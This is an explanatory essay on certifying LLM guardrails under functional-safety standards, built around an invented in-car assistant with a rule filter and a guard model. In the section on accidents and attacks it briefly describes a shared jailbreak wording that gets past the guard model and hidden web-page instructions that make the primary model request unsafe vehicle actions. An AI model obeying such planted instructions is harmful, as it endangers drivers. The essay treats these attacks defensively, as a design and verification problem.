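IEC 61508 grades safety functions by Safety Integrity Level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4. Carrone gives two sets of target failure rates for these levels. The low-demand set applies to functions that have to act no more than once a year. The other set is expressed per hour and applies to functions that act more often or run continuously.

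| Level | Low demand: chance of failure each time | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, roughly the number of hours in a year.

If the hypothetical fleet receives 100 hazardous requests a day, and the guard model must handle all of them and misses 1%, one gets through each day.

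| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | Matching range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of the whole fleet | 1 ÷ 24 | 0.042 per hour | None |
| One hour driven, at an hour a day per car | 1 ÷ 500,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | SIL 1 |
| One calendar hour per car | 1 ÷ (500,000 × 24) | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour | SIL 3 |
| One hazardous request | 1 ÷ 100 | 10⁻² per request | SIL 1, low demand |

The guard model is the same in every row. The calendar-hour figure reaches the SIL 3 range only because it includes the 23 hours a day when the car is parked and nobody is at risk. Harmless requests should not count as demands, because they give the guard model no hazard to stop. A developer who included them in the denominator would get one miss per million requests and appear to do better than SIL 4 requires.

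Hours driven are the most sensible basis for the risk to one driver. The low-demand column is also defensible, because an average car in this fleet receives a hazardous request only about once in 14 years. The fleet figure depends on the number of cars, so it would fall to a hundredth if the company had only 5,000, although each driver's risk would stay the same. A regulator might still care about the fleet figure, since one miss a day means 365 a year.

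Suppose the team settled on ASIL B for tired drivers. Lohn's approximate figure for that level is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a twentieth of the guard model's rate per hour driven. To meet it, the guard model could miss only one hazardous request in 2,000 instead of one in 100, and the team would need many tests to show that it did. The figure is only a reference point, because ISO 26262 sets its hourly targets for random hardware failures.

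The guard model could reach the same hourly error rate as a camera system with a much less accurate classifier, because it faces a hazardous request only once in 5,000 hours of driving. Lohn calculates that a classifier processing ten images a second would need 99.999997% accuracy to keep to one error in 1,000 hours, the weakest aviation target.

A failure rate within a SIL's target range is also not enough to claim that SIL. Carrone explains that nobody can show that a software-based system has met the continuous targets. The targets set how rigorous development must be. SIL 1 already requires documented and repeatable processes, thorough verification and validation, and independent assessment. A team that measured a 1% miss rate but kept no such records could not claim SIL 1, whatever denominator it used to calculate the rate.

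### Accidents and attacks

All these rates assume that the requests come from ordinary drivers. Suppose someone finds a wording that always gets past the guard model and posts it online as a joke. If 1,000 owners try it each day, daily misses rise from one to 1,001 with no change to the guard model, and the rate per hour driven rises to 2 × 10⁻³, which is outside every SIL range.

Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which means protecting the system from hostile surroundings. The two analyses therefore use different inputs. A safety engineer can estimate how often drivers are tired, but past frequencies are of little use for predicting an attacker who changes his method after each failure.

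ISO/SAE 21434 is the security counterpart of ISO 26262, and DO-326A, which sets out a security process for aircraft airworthiness, is the counterpart of DO-178C. Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers rate how feasible an attack is, for example by the time, expertise and equipment it needs. They also rate its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy. An attack that exposed the driver's messages could therefore get a risk rating under ISO/SAE 21434, although it would get no ASIL under ISO 26262. DO-326A is narrower because it covers only deliberate electronic interference that could affect aircraft safety.

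A threat can also be a hazard, and Khlaaf recommends making threat analysis part of a wider safety assessment. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 partly does this. Its scope, given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires teams to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during hazard analysis but leaves detailed security requirements to other standards.

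The mirror rule shows why a shared list of hazards is useful. Hidden instructions on a web page might cause the primary model to request folded mirrors at 110 km/h. The rule filter would block that call just as it blocks the driver's, because it checks only the function and the speed. An attacker would have to falsify the speed signal or alter the filter, and protecting both is a conventional part of vehicle security. The guard model is more exposed because anyone who can supply text can try to get past it.

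### Whether integrity levels apply to AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, advises against AI at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, explain that AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and verify against its requirements. They conclude that IEC 61508 practically forbids AI in many critical systems. They add that ISO 26262 contains no such advice, because it does not mention AI.

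Braband and Schäbe read the advice more narrowly. They take the entry in the standard's table, "artificial intelligence / fault correction", to mean AI that responds to faults in a control system and makes the system unpredictable. On their reading, AI that performs the control function itself would be a feature and fall outside the entry. The wording supports them, but the reading is less helpful for a guard model than for a network that steers a car, because a guard model exists to catch another component's mistakes and the standard's explanation of the entry also mentions supervisory actions.

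The advice may change. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on the third edition closes on 13 November 2026. The draft that BSI published sorts AI into technology classes. It applies to class I on its own and to class II with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, the draft mentions integrity levels only for the hardware that runs the software. A guard model's developer would therefore have to determine the model's class before claiming a SIL for it.

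There is also a wider dispute about whether integrity levels suit AI at all. Khlaaf argues that developers cannot quantify the failures of machine learning as they can those of conventional control equipment, which makes it hard to set a tolerable risk. She adds that many of the techniques that justify confidence in ordinary software, such as static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal verification (mathematical proof), do not transfer to trained models. In her view, even perfect versions of these techniques would not fully justify confidence in a model, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

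Braband and Schäbe argue that the integrity level depends on the consequences of failure, regardless of the technology used. They treat the control system as a black box in the hazard analysis, and only the rules for assessing it may differ for AI. Their worked example for SIL 1 allots the algorithm half of the permitted failure probability of 0.1 per demand, or 0.05. A guard model with a 1% miss rate could fit within that share, but the whole allowance at SIL 4 is only 0.0001.

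The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because assigning a level and showing that a component meets it are separate steps. Braband and Schäbe are right about assigning the level, since folding the mirrors at speed is equally dangerous whether hand-written code or a neural network should have prevented it. Khlaaf's second obstacle concerns showing that the component meets the level. Her objection there is strong, since Braband and Schäbe themselves find the mathematics complicated even for a classifier with a single input. Her first obstacle does affect the assignment, but AI is not the main cause in the case of the sleepy driver, because a team would have the same trouble rating bad advice from a person on a telephone helpline.

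Braband and Schäbe argue that an AI can avoid an extensive safety assessment if its failure has no critical consequences, or if a sufficiently simple conventional system checks every dangerous decision and meets the required integrity level. The mirror rule fits the second option, because the rule filter can meet ASIL B while the primary model stays at QM. For tired drivers, a keyword table could trigger a fixed warning to stop, but it would cover only the phrasings its engineers thought of. If that hazard needs an integrity level, the guard model will have to meet at least part of it.

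## Requirements and traceability

Once a guardrail has an integrity level, its engineers have to write requirements and trace each one to code and tests. They can do this in the usual way for a rule filter, but for a guard model they can't trace a requirement to particular weights.

### How the standards refine a requirement

DO-178C places two layers of software requirements between the system requirements and the source code. High-level requirements describe what the software must do. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them "without further information" (DO-178C, quoted in Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*).

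Engineers record a link, or trace, at each step. A trace can be as simple as a requirement's number in a comment above a function. They follow the traces in both directions. If a requirement leads to no code, somebody probably forgot to implement it. If a piece of code leads back to no requirement, it may do something nobody wanted. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) notes that such code counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly.

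Derived requirements arise from design decisions and have no parent requirement in the layer above. Engineers must pass them to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation authority, reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C and found that it depends on this separate assessment. Following DO-178C shows that software meets its requirements, but the software is safe only if those requirements already include everything needed for safety.

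DO-178C sets more objectives for requirements at higher software levels. At level D, high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and be accurate and consistent, although Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C never defines "accurate". At level C and above, high-level requirements must also be verifiable, and the objectives for low-level requirements also apply.

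*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a similar chain in ISO 26262. The team derives safety goals from the hazard analysis and refines them into functional safety requirements, then into technical safety requirements for particular components, and then into software and hardware safety requirements. According to *From Natural Language to Semi-Formal Notation Requirements for Automotive Safety* (2015), these requirements must be unambiguous, consistent, verifiable and complete.

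*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) explains that a requirement is unambiguous if it has exactly one reasonable interpretation, and verifiable if engineers can check it with a finite, affordable test, inspection or analysis. *Requirements on Safety Extensions*, from the automotive software partnership AUTOSAR, adds that each requirement should contain only one demand. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) notes that engineers can define completeness only relative to something else, such as the results of a hazard analysis.

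### A rule that traces to its tests

Suppose an in-car assistant can change the driving mode, for instance to an off-road mode that raises the car and weakens its stability control. The team decides not to allow mode changes above 5 km/h.

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The assistant must not alter the car's handling at speed |
| System requirement | No driving-mode change by the assistant above 5 km/h |
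| High-level requirement | The rule filter refuses any call to the driving-mode function if the speed is above 5.00 km/h or unknown |
| Low-level requirement | Read the speed in hundredths of a km/h; refuse if the value exceeds 500, is missing or is more than 100 milliseconds old; otherwise allow |
| Source code | One short function, headed by the requirement's number |
| Tests | Calls at 4.99, 5.00, 5.01 and 110 km/h, with no speed value, and with a value 101 milliseconds old |
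| Results | A stored record of the verdict in each test |

To refine the rule, the team has to settle details that the original sentence left open, such as what happens at exactly 5 km/h. The low-level requirement specifies hundredths of a km/h to avoid the rounding error that affected the mirror filter. A strict reader of AUTOSAR's rule would also split the high-level requirement in two, one for a known speed and one for an unknown speed.

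The 100-millisecond limit is a derived requirement, because nothing in the layers above mentions it. The safety team would have to review it and might ask whether a driver whose speed sensor has failed can still leave off-road mode by pressing a button.

Tracing code back to requirements is useful too. A programmer might have added an exception that allows any mode change while a demonstration setting is on, so that dealers can show the feature to customers. A reviewer who looks for the requirement behind the exception will find none, and can have it removed before a customer's car leaves the factory with the setting on.

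### Where "block dangerous advice" stops

The second requirement starts out in the same way.

| Link | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | The assistant must not encourage an unfit driver to keep driving |
| System requirement | Block dangerous advice |
| High-level requirement | The guard model blocks any reply that would help a driver who reports being sleepy to keep driving |
| Low-level requirement | None that a programmer could turn into code |
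| Source code | A general program for running a neural network, which would look the same if the guard model blocked swearing |
| Weights | Millions or billions of numbers set by training, with no trace from any of them to a requirement |
| Tests | Labelled sample conversations, which trace only to the high-level requirement |

Aravantinos and Diehl explain why the fourth row is empty. If engineers could break the task into precise smaller tasks, they could program those by hand. They use neural networks where that approach has failed, so the difficulty lies in the task as much as in the network. The keyword table that missed "nodding off" was an attempt to break this task down by hand.

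Tracing backward from the weights to the requirements also fails. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) explain in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* that nobody can follow the effect of a single parameter through to the output. Unwanted behaviour, such as blocking harmless questions about night shifts, is therefore as hard to find in the weights as a phrasing the guardrail fails to catch. Derived requirements are hidden for the same reason, and *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of neural networks at level C, calls it practically infeasible to identify them directly.

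*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) avoids part of the problem by treating the trained network as the low-level requirement. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can write code from it without further information, as DO-178C's definition of a low-level requirement specifies. The gap in traceability is then between the high-level requirement and the network. This gap violates no objective at level D, and the paper concludes that a network that has stopped learning can meet every objective at that level.

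The study concerned a kind of network common in image recognition, but a guard model also consists of simple arithmetic, so the argument could help with a flight-deck guard model at level D. It is less convincing at higher levels, where a reviewer is supposed to read the low-level requirements and compare them with the layer above, because nobody can do that with a list of weights.

### A written policy

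One substitute is a content policy that defines dangerous advice and gives worked examples. Zietsman argues that aviation's rules for requirements do not work for AI systems but still suit the documents that govern them, such as a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives an LLM). The document stays the same between runs, so a reviewer can check it for gaps and contradictions even if the model's behaviour varies. Zietsman uses this argument to promote his own checklist for such documents, but the argument does not depend on the checklist.

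He also distinguishes evidence that exists from evidence that is adequate. An instruction to "review outputs before accepting them" is inadequate without criteria for the review. "Block dangerous advice" has the same weakness. A policy for the invented assistant could define what counts as reporting sleepiness and then specify which replies to block or allow. The guard model should block a suggestion to open the window and turn up the music, but allow directions to the nearest services. It should also allow advice to stop, drink a coffee and take a nap before driving on, because the driver would stop first.

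Some guard models can take such a policy as input. Dong and colleagues describe how a developer can adapt Llama Guard by writing the categories it should detect. They add that this doesn't guarantee reliable results, because the verdict depends on how well the model interprets those categories. A good policy gives the team a clearer requirement and better labels for its data, but the team still has to show that the guard model follows the policy.

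### Data as requirements

Another proposal is to specify the data when nobody can fully specify the behaviour. ISO 26262 expects the specification of a software unit to be detailed enough to implement. For machine learning, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) proposes adapting the software safety requirements to include the strongest partial description of behaviour that the team can write, such as "always block a reply that recommends a stimulant to a driver", and requirements for the training, validation and test data.

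Aravantinos and Diehl replace the low-level requirements with the training data, the architecture and the learning settings, which together determine the trained network. To justify individual training examples, they add a "domain coverage model", which divides the subject into parts. For a network that recognises obstacles in towns, the parts might include one-way streets and roundabouts. For a guardrail that recognises when a driver is sleepy, they might include plain statements, hints such as "my eyes keep closing", and passengers who speak up on the driver's behalf. Each example traces to a part, and each part to the high-level requirement. The data has a gap if any part has no examples, and a part that contains half of the examples is too broad to justify any of them.

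They also want each version of the network to trace to the previous one, with a measurement showing that it is better. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it was the first.

The SAFECOMP safety conference rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that the coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection is fair, because a record of what the network saw in training does not show what it learned. Developers also often make guard models by fine-tuning a general language model, as Meta did with Llama Guard, and Aravantinos and Diehl concede that their traces do not cover a fine-tuned network's earlier training. Most of the text that shaped the guard model's weights would therefore not be traced to its requirements.

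Durand and colleagues ask for less. They recommend recording how a network was trained, but for certification they require only the files needed to run the network and test data that a separate team keeps from the developers. They compare this with qualifying hardware by its performance. This approach suits a guard model better, since few carmakers could obtain the text used to train a general language model. However, the test data must then reveal unwanted behaviour, such as blocked questions about night shifts, because a backward trace will not reveal it.

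### Targets for each category of harm

A requirement can also set a maximum error rate. In an illustrative hazard analysis by Durand and colleagues, failing to detect a runway is a major failure, with a permitted probability of one in 10,000 per approach. Engineers could, at least in principle, test a similar requirement for a guardrail: "When a driver reports being sleepy, the guard model misses no more than one dangerous reply in 2,000."

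The target needs to name the category of harm because an average can hide a serious weakness. If two of the fleet's 100 daily hazardous requests come from sleepy drivers, a guard model that misses one of those two and catches all the others has a miss rate of 1% overall but 50% for sleepy drivers.

Some requirements make sense only as rates. Dong and colleagues expect definitions of fairness to concern the distribution of a model's replies, so a tester could not judge fairness from one reply. For the assistant, a fairness requirement might limit the difference in false alarm rates between drivers speaking their native language and drivers speaking a second language.

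### When labellers disagree

A measured miss rate depends on whether people label each test item as dangerous or harmless. Dong and colleagues found some harms hard to define, and *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) adds offensive replies to that list. Neither work measures how often labellers disagree, so the figures in the following example are invented.

Three people label 1,000 replies to drivers. They agree that 60 are dangerous and 880 are harmless, and they disagree about the other 60. Two of the three label 25 of the disputed replies dangerous. The guard model blocks only the 60 replies that all three label dangerous.

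| Rule for calling a reply dangerous | Dangerous replies | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three labellers agree | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| At least two agree | 85 | 25 | 29% |
| At least one says so | 120 | 60 | 50% |

The guard model behaves the same way in every row, so a requirement that sets a maximum miss rate is ambiguous unless it includes the rule for settling disagreements.

Some disagreement between labellers comes from a vague policy, and the team can reduce it by adding cases to the policy. Labellers who disagreed about the coffee and nap advice should agree once the policy covers it, even if they think the policy is wrong. An unambiguous requirement has only one meaning. Validation tests whether that meaning leads to safe driving, and experts on fatigue may well overrule the policy at that stage.

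Labellers will still disagree about some replies, because no policy can foresee every case. If they split over one dangerous reply in 50, the team cannot convincingly verify a target of one miss in 2,000, since the disputed replies would outnumber the permitted misses by 40 to 1. The team could set the guard model to block disputed replies too, which would cause more false alarms, or it could set a looser target and rely on another safeguard to catch what the guard model misses.

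Safety engineers outside AI already work with requirements that call for judgement. *What was Said, What was not Said* (2025) discusses IEC 61511, a safety standard for process plants such as refineries, which requires safety requirements to be clear, precise and verifiable. The paper notes that many are nevertheless subjective, and recommends that an expert assessor judge those from the design documents. An assessor could do this for the content policy, which can be read in full, but not for each verdict of a guard model that handles a million requests a day.

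### Conflicting requirements

Under ISO 26262, a requirement should not contradict itself or any other requirement, but guardrail requirements often conflict. Dong and colleagues list conflicts between fairness and privacy and between privacy and robustness, and discuss the conflict between safety and usefulness at more length. They cite a study in which ChatGPT's answers to sensitive questions shrank from over 600 characters to about 140 between March and June 2023, though this does not show that a guardrail caused the change. Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticized the study, thought that changes in GPT-4's performance probably had more to do with fine-tuning and the choice of test questions than with any loss of ability.

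General rules can also conflict with the needs of a particular domain. For example, a general filter against violent language might block the word "kill", which could prevent a driver with a stuck accelerator from getting an answer when she asks how to kill the engine.

Dong and colleagues suggest that a multidisciplinary group should work out and justify the requirements for each context. They draw on socio-technical theory, which treats people and technology as parts of one system, and on a healthcare method that brings local stakeholders together. For the assistant, the group might include sleep researchers, driving instructors and professional night drivers. Such a group would probably catch the problem with "kill the engine", because a driving instructor would spot it sooner than a specialist in online abuse. Dong and colleagues do not explain how the group should decide when its members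 disagree.

One proposed way to resolve conflicts between requirements is a 1998 method by van Lamsweerde and others that combines logic with decision theory. For an LLM assistant in a car, the team could use logic to find requests to which two rules give opposite answers, and decision theory to weigh the harm of each answer. The team could then write an exception for questions about stopping the car.

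Some conflicts are trade-offs between error rates, and for these Dong and colleagues suggest using the Pareto front. The table compares four versions of the assistant's guard model, again with invented figures.

| Version | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Misses per day | Harmless requests blocked per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 1 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.2% | 4% | 0.2 | 40,000 |
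| D | 1% | 2% | 1 | 20,000 |

The team can discard D, because B misses no more hazards and blocks half as many harmless requests. A, B and C form the Pareto front. To choose between them, someone has to decide how many blocked harmless requests are worth one fewer missed hazard. If the safety requirement allows at most one miss in 2,000 (0.05%), none of the four is acceptable, however useful the assistant would be.

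### Open-ended and narrow uses

A general chatbot may be asked about anything, so its developer cannot list every hazard in advance. If completeness can be defined only relative to a list of hazards, nobody can write a complete set of requirements for that chatbot's guardrail. Perfect traceability would not help with a hazard that nobody had thought of. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C would not be enough on its own for communities whose software developers normally write their own requirements, and guardrail developers often do.

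Dong and colleagues accept that guardrails cannot resolve every conflict and recommend designing them for "specific, well-defined scenarios". The assistant's vehicle functions fit that description. If it can call 40 functions, the team can decide when to allow each one and refuse everything else. The resulting list of rules covers all of those functions, and each rule can be traced separately to code and tests.

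Speech is harder to narrow because a driver can say anything, but the team can limit the answers. Suppose the assistant may speak only replies from a list of 300 that the multidisciplinary group has reviewed. A short program can check that a reply is on the list, so this requirement traces to code and tests as fully as the driving-mode rule does. The primary model could still pick the wrong reply for a sleepy driver, but it could no longer generate a list of tricks for staying awake. The restriction would also remove most of what an LLM offers drivers who want a conversation.

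## Verification by review, test and code coverage

Under both standards, engineers use reviews, analyses and tests to check that the guardrail meets its requirements, then measure how much of its code the tests exercised. These methods suit a rule filter. A guard model can also be tested, but engineers cannot usefully review its weights, and even full code coverage is almost no evidence of how well it judges content.

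### What counts as verification

In DO-178C, a review is a judgement by someone who reads the item, often with a checklist. An analysis produces evidence that another engineer could reproduce, such as a calculation of the longest time a function can take. Tests run the software. Engineers derive them from the requirements, not the code, and must include both normal and abnormal inputs, such as a speed signal with an impossible value. Dmitriev and colleagues count 43 verification objectives in the standard's tables.

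ISO 26262 lists methods instead. The 2011 edition of Part 6 gives eight for verifying the design and code of a software unit, from a walk-through, in which the author leads colleagues through the code, to formal verification. It also lists five kinds of unit test, including fault injection, in which testers corrupt something to see how the software responds. Of its four ways to choose test cases, one is to test at a boundary and on either side of it, as the calls at 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 km/h did for the driving-mode rule.

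Engineers then check the tests. Requirements coverage shows whether every requirement has tests. Structural coverage shows which parts of the code those tests ran. If the tests missed a part, the tests or the requirements may be incomplete, or the code may do something no requirement calls for. Engineers would find the dealers' demonstration setting this way, because no test based on a requirement would switch it on.

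### Three measures of structural coverage

Statement coverage requires the tests to execute every statement in the program. Decision coverage requires them to produce both outcomes of every decision, such as whether to refuse a call. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also applies to the conditions inside a decision, which are the true-or-false checks joined by "and" or "or". The tests must show that changing each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. DO-178C requires statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at level B and adds MC/DC at level A.

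Suppose the invented assistant can recline the seats. The rule filter must refuse if the car is either rolling or in gear, and the seat is either the driver's or has a child in it. Five tests are enough to achieve MC/DC for these four conditions.

| Test | Rolling? | In gear? | Driver's seat? | Child in seat? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No | Allow |
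| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No | Allow |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Refuse |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the car is rolling, so they show that this condition affects the decision. Tests 2 and 3 do the same for the gear, 1 and 4 for the driver's seat, and 4 and 5 for the child. A decision with four separate conditions needs at least five tests, while trying every combination would take 16. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests, and trying every combination would take 1,024.

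Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full statement and decision coverage. But suppose the child check mistakenly always reads the sensor in the front passenger seat, whichever seat the driver names. Tests 1 and 2 would still pass, while test 5, with a child in the back, would fail.

MC/DC cannot reveal a condition that the programmer forgot. If the code contained no check for a child, it would have three conditions, and the first four tests would give full MC/DC. Only a test based on the requirement would reveal the gap, which is why the standards call for both kinds of coverage.

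### Why code coverage says little about a guard model

The program that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. For each layer, it multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function to the result. It follows the same steps for harmless and dangerous requests, so almost any input executes nearly all of its statements.

*DeepXplore* (2017), a paper on testing neural networks, measured code coverage on 15 networks for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code for every network. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore conclude that developers can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for a network, but that the coverage does not represent what the network does.

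Code coverage does not measure whether a guard model's weights are right, because coverage tools treat the weights as data, even though they determine the model's verdicts. If the assistant's team replaced the weights with random numbers, the tests would run the same lines and produce the same coverage report, but the guard model could no longer tell a sleepy driver's message apart from a question about the weather.

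Coverage is still worth measuring for the ordinary code around the network. That code might contain a branch that cuts off the start of a long conversation, where the driver said she was tired. If no test had reached that branch, a coverage report would show it. Engineers can treat this code like any other program, provided they don't present its coverage as evidence about the guard model's judgement.

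### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests cover. A neuron, one of the network's small computing units, counts as covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes neuron coverage as the counterpart of statement coverage.

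The early results were encouraging. The ten inputs that executed all the code covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and at most 1.5% in the networks for classifying photographs. The measure also seemed to reflect what the inputs contained. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit activated an average of 74 neurons in common, while two images of different digits shared 46.

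Other researchers proposed finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several. One divides the range of each neuron's output in training into sections and checks how many sections the tests reach. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents a tool that computes six measures, including a version of MC/DC for neural networks.

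Later studies weakened the case for neuron coverage. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) calls the measure coarse and insufficient. It cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost every neuron, and reports that testers could still find faulty behaviour after reaching 100%. The threshold may partly explain the contrast with the 34% in *DeepXplore*, which found that a higher threshold lowers coverage considerably. If so, a developer could improve the score by lowering the threshold. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) mainly found that a network's coverage has only a limited correlation with its robustness.

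Research on these measures continues, for instance in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025), but much of it concerns image networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* also argues that one of the finer measures assumes a fully connected network and does not extend to attention networks, which include language models.

Even a well-designed measure of neuron coverage would not help an engineer decide what to do about a gap, as code coverage does. When a report shows that no test reached a line of code, she can read the line, see what it is for, and then write a test, add a requirement or delete the line. She cannot read an uncovered neuron to see what it is for. She could search for an input that activates it, but she would not know whether that input mattered to any requirement.

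### How far formal verification reaches

Formal verification proves that software behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. The seat rule has only 16 combinations of conditions, so a computer can check them all. For a neural network, researchers usually try to prove that no small change to a known input can alter the answer. According to Durand and colleagues, the tools available in 2023 were slow and could handle only small networks of a simple type. One success was a network for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

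Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Red-Teaming* why these tools do not work on guard models. Guard models are commonly transformers, the deep networks behind modern language models. A verification tool has to approximate each layer's possible outputs, and over many layers the approximations add up until the result is too loose to be useful. Text also lacks a natural scale for small changes. Making pixels slightly brighter or darker rarely alters an image's meaning, but changing one letter turns "I'm not tired" into "I'm now tired".

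Their solution is to verify only the guard model's last step. By then, the transformer has converted the text into a long list of numbers. The last step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, and compares the score with a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic texts through the transformer, treated each resulting list as a point in space, and drew a box around the points. Because the last step is so simple, they could calculate the exact lowest score in the box. If that score is above the threshold, the guard model blocks every text whose list falls in the box.

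Suppose there are only two numbers instead of thousands. The box runs from 1 to 3 for the first number and from 0 to 4 for the second, and the weights are 2 and −1. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which converts to a score of 0.12. If the threshold is 0.5, this score is below it, so the box contains a point that the guard model would let through.

Kezins and colleagues trained three guard models, the largest based on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Every box they tried on all three models contained such a point. They call these points "safety holes", but the name may overstate the danger. A box drawn around scattered points also encloses empty space, and the researchers cannot convert a point back into text, so some of the holes may not correspond to any text a person could write.

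A successful proof would also have had a narrow scope. A single box for the Llama model contained only 23% of the toxic texts held back for testing. The proof would not have covered the other 77%, or a sleepy driver's message that the transformer placed outside the box.

The study also used a looser method, which replaces the box with a statistical description of where toxic texts tend to fall. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, certified coverage was 90% for the guard model based on GPT-2, 80% for the Llama model and 55% for the one based on BERT, an older and smaller network. These figures depend on how well the description fits texts not yet collected, so they are closer to a test result than to a proof about the guard model.

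### The methods of ISO 26262, one by one

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reviews the 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the 2011 edition. It assumes that developers use machine learning only inside individual units and write the surrounding architecture by hand. A guard model fits into the assistant in the same way. The paper sorts the 34 techniques for units into three groups.

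| Judgement | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies as it stands | Testing at boundary values | The tester doesn't need to know how the unit works |
| Applies if adapted | Walk-through | Colleagues cannot follow a network's reasoning as they would follow code |
| Does not apply | No multiple use of variable names | A trained network has no variable names |

About 40% of the techniques fell into the last group. Many of the highly recommended techniques that still applied were for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

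Ten of the 34 techniques behind the 40% figure are design principles for code, such as limiting the use of pointers. Ignoring these principles does no harm in itself in a network. But their purpose is to make software easy to understand, so that a reviewer can spot mistakes, and nothing else about a network serves that purpose. Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard state the intent of each technique. For example, it could require accepted ways of making an implementation clearer, instead of a rule about variable names.

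In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki assessed every requirement in Part 6 of ISO 26262 and counted 83 methods. They calculated what share of the methods would remain applicable despite two obstacles, giving double weight to those that the standard highly recommends.

| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
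| A specification, but nobody can interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A guard model with a good content policy is closer to the second row. Its developers would keep almost all the testing methods but lose about three-quarters of the verification methods, including inspection, which Borg and colleagues also say needs special treatment. They would probably keep fewer methods than the second row shows, because that row assumes a complete specification and a content policy is only a partial one.

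Testing is also harder than one would expect from the 97% figure. The standard requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki infer that every failed test is serious at every ASIL. A programmer can correct the seat rule until it passes all its tests. But testing a guard model with a 1% miss rate on 10,000 hazardous requests would produce about 100 failures, which testers would have to assess and could not correct one by one.

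Salay and Czarnecki adapted Part 6 by amending three requirements and adding 12. One addition applies at the start of development and requires engineers to program by hand any safety requirement they can specify completely. Under this rule, the mirror, driving-mode and seat rules would stay in the rule filter, and the guard model would handle only the dangerous advice. Other additions cover collecting and checking the data, and choosing the most interpretable type of model that can do the job.

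Another new requirement is to find out why each test passed or failed. For example, a guard model that blocks every conversation containing the word "tired" would pass many tests about sleepy drivers. But it would also block a driver who says she is tired of the radio and miss one who says her eyes keep closing. Testers could look for this fault by changing one word of a test conversation at a time, although that only samples the model's behaviour.

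The amended coverage requirement is more dated. Salay and Czarnecki keep the standard's table of statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, and in their discussion they suggest neuron coverage and the network version of MC/DC as similar measures for neural networks. They wrote in 2018, before the critical studies of 2019. They also ask for tests that cover the range of possible inputs, which does not depend on measuring neurons.

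### A neural network at DAL D and DAL C

Dmitriev and colleagues tried to apply DO-178C to a neural network without changing the standard. For DAL D, they treat the trained network as a low-level requirement that the software engineers receive ready-made. DAL D has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage, but the engineers must still cover the high-level requirements with tests, as they can for any other software.

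They considered classifying the weights as parameter data instead, like a configuration table that the program reads. DO-178C would then require them to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights, which they judged impossible for a large network.

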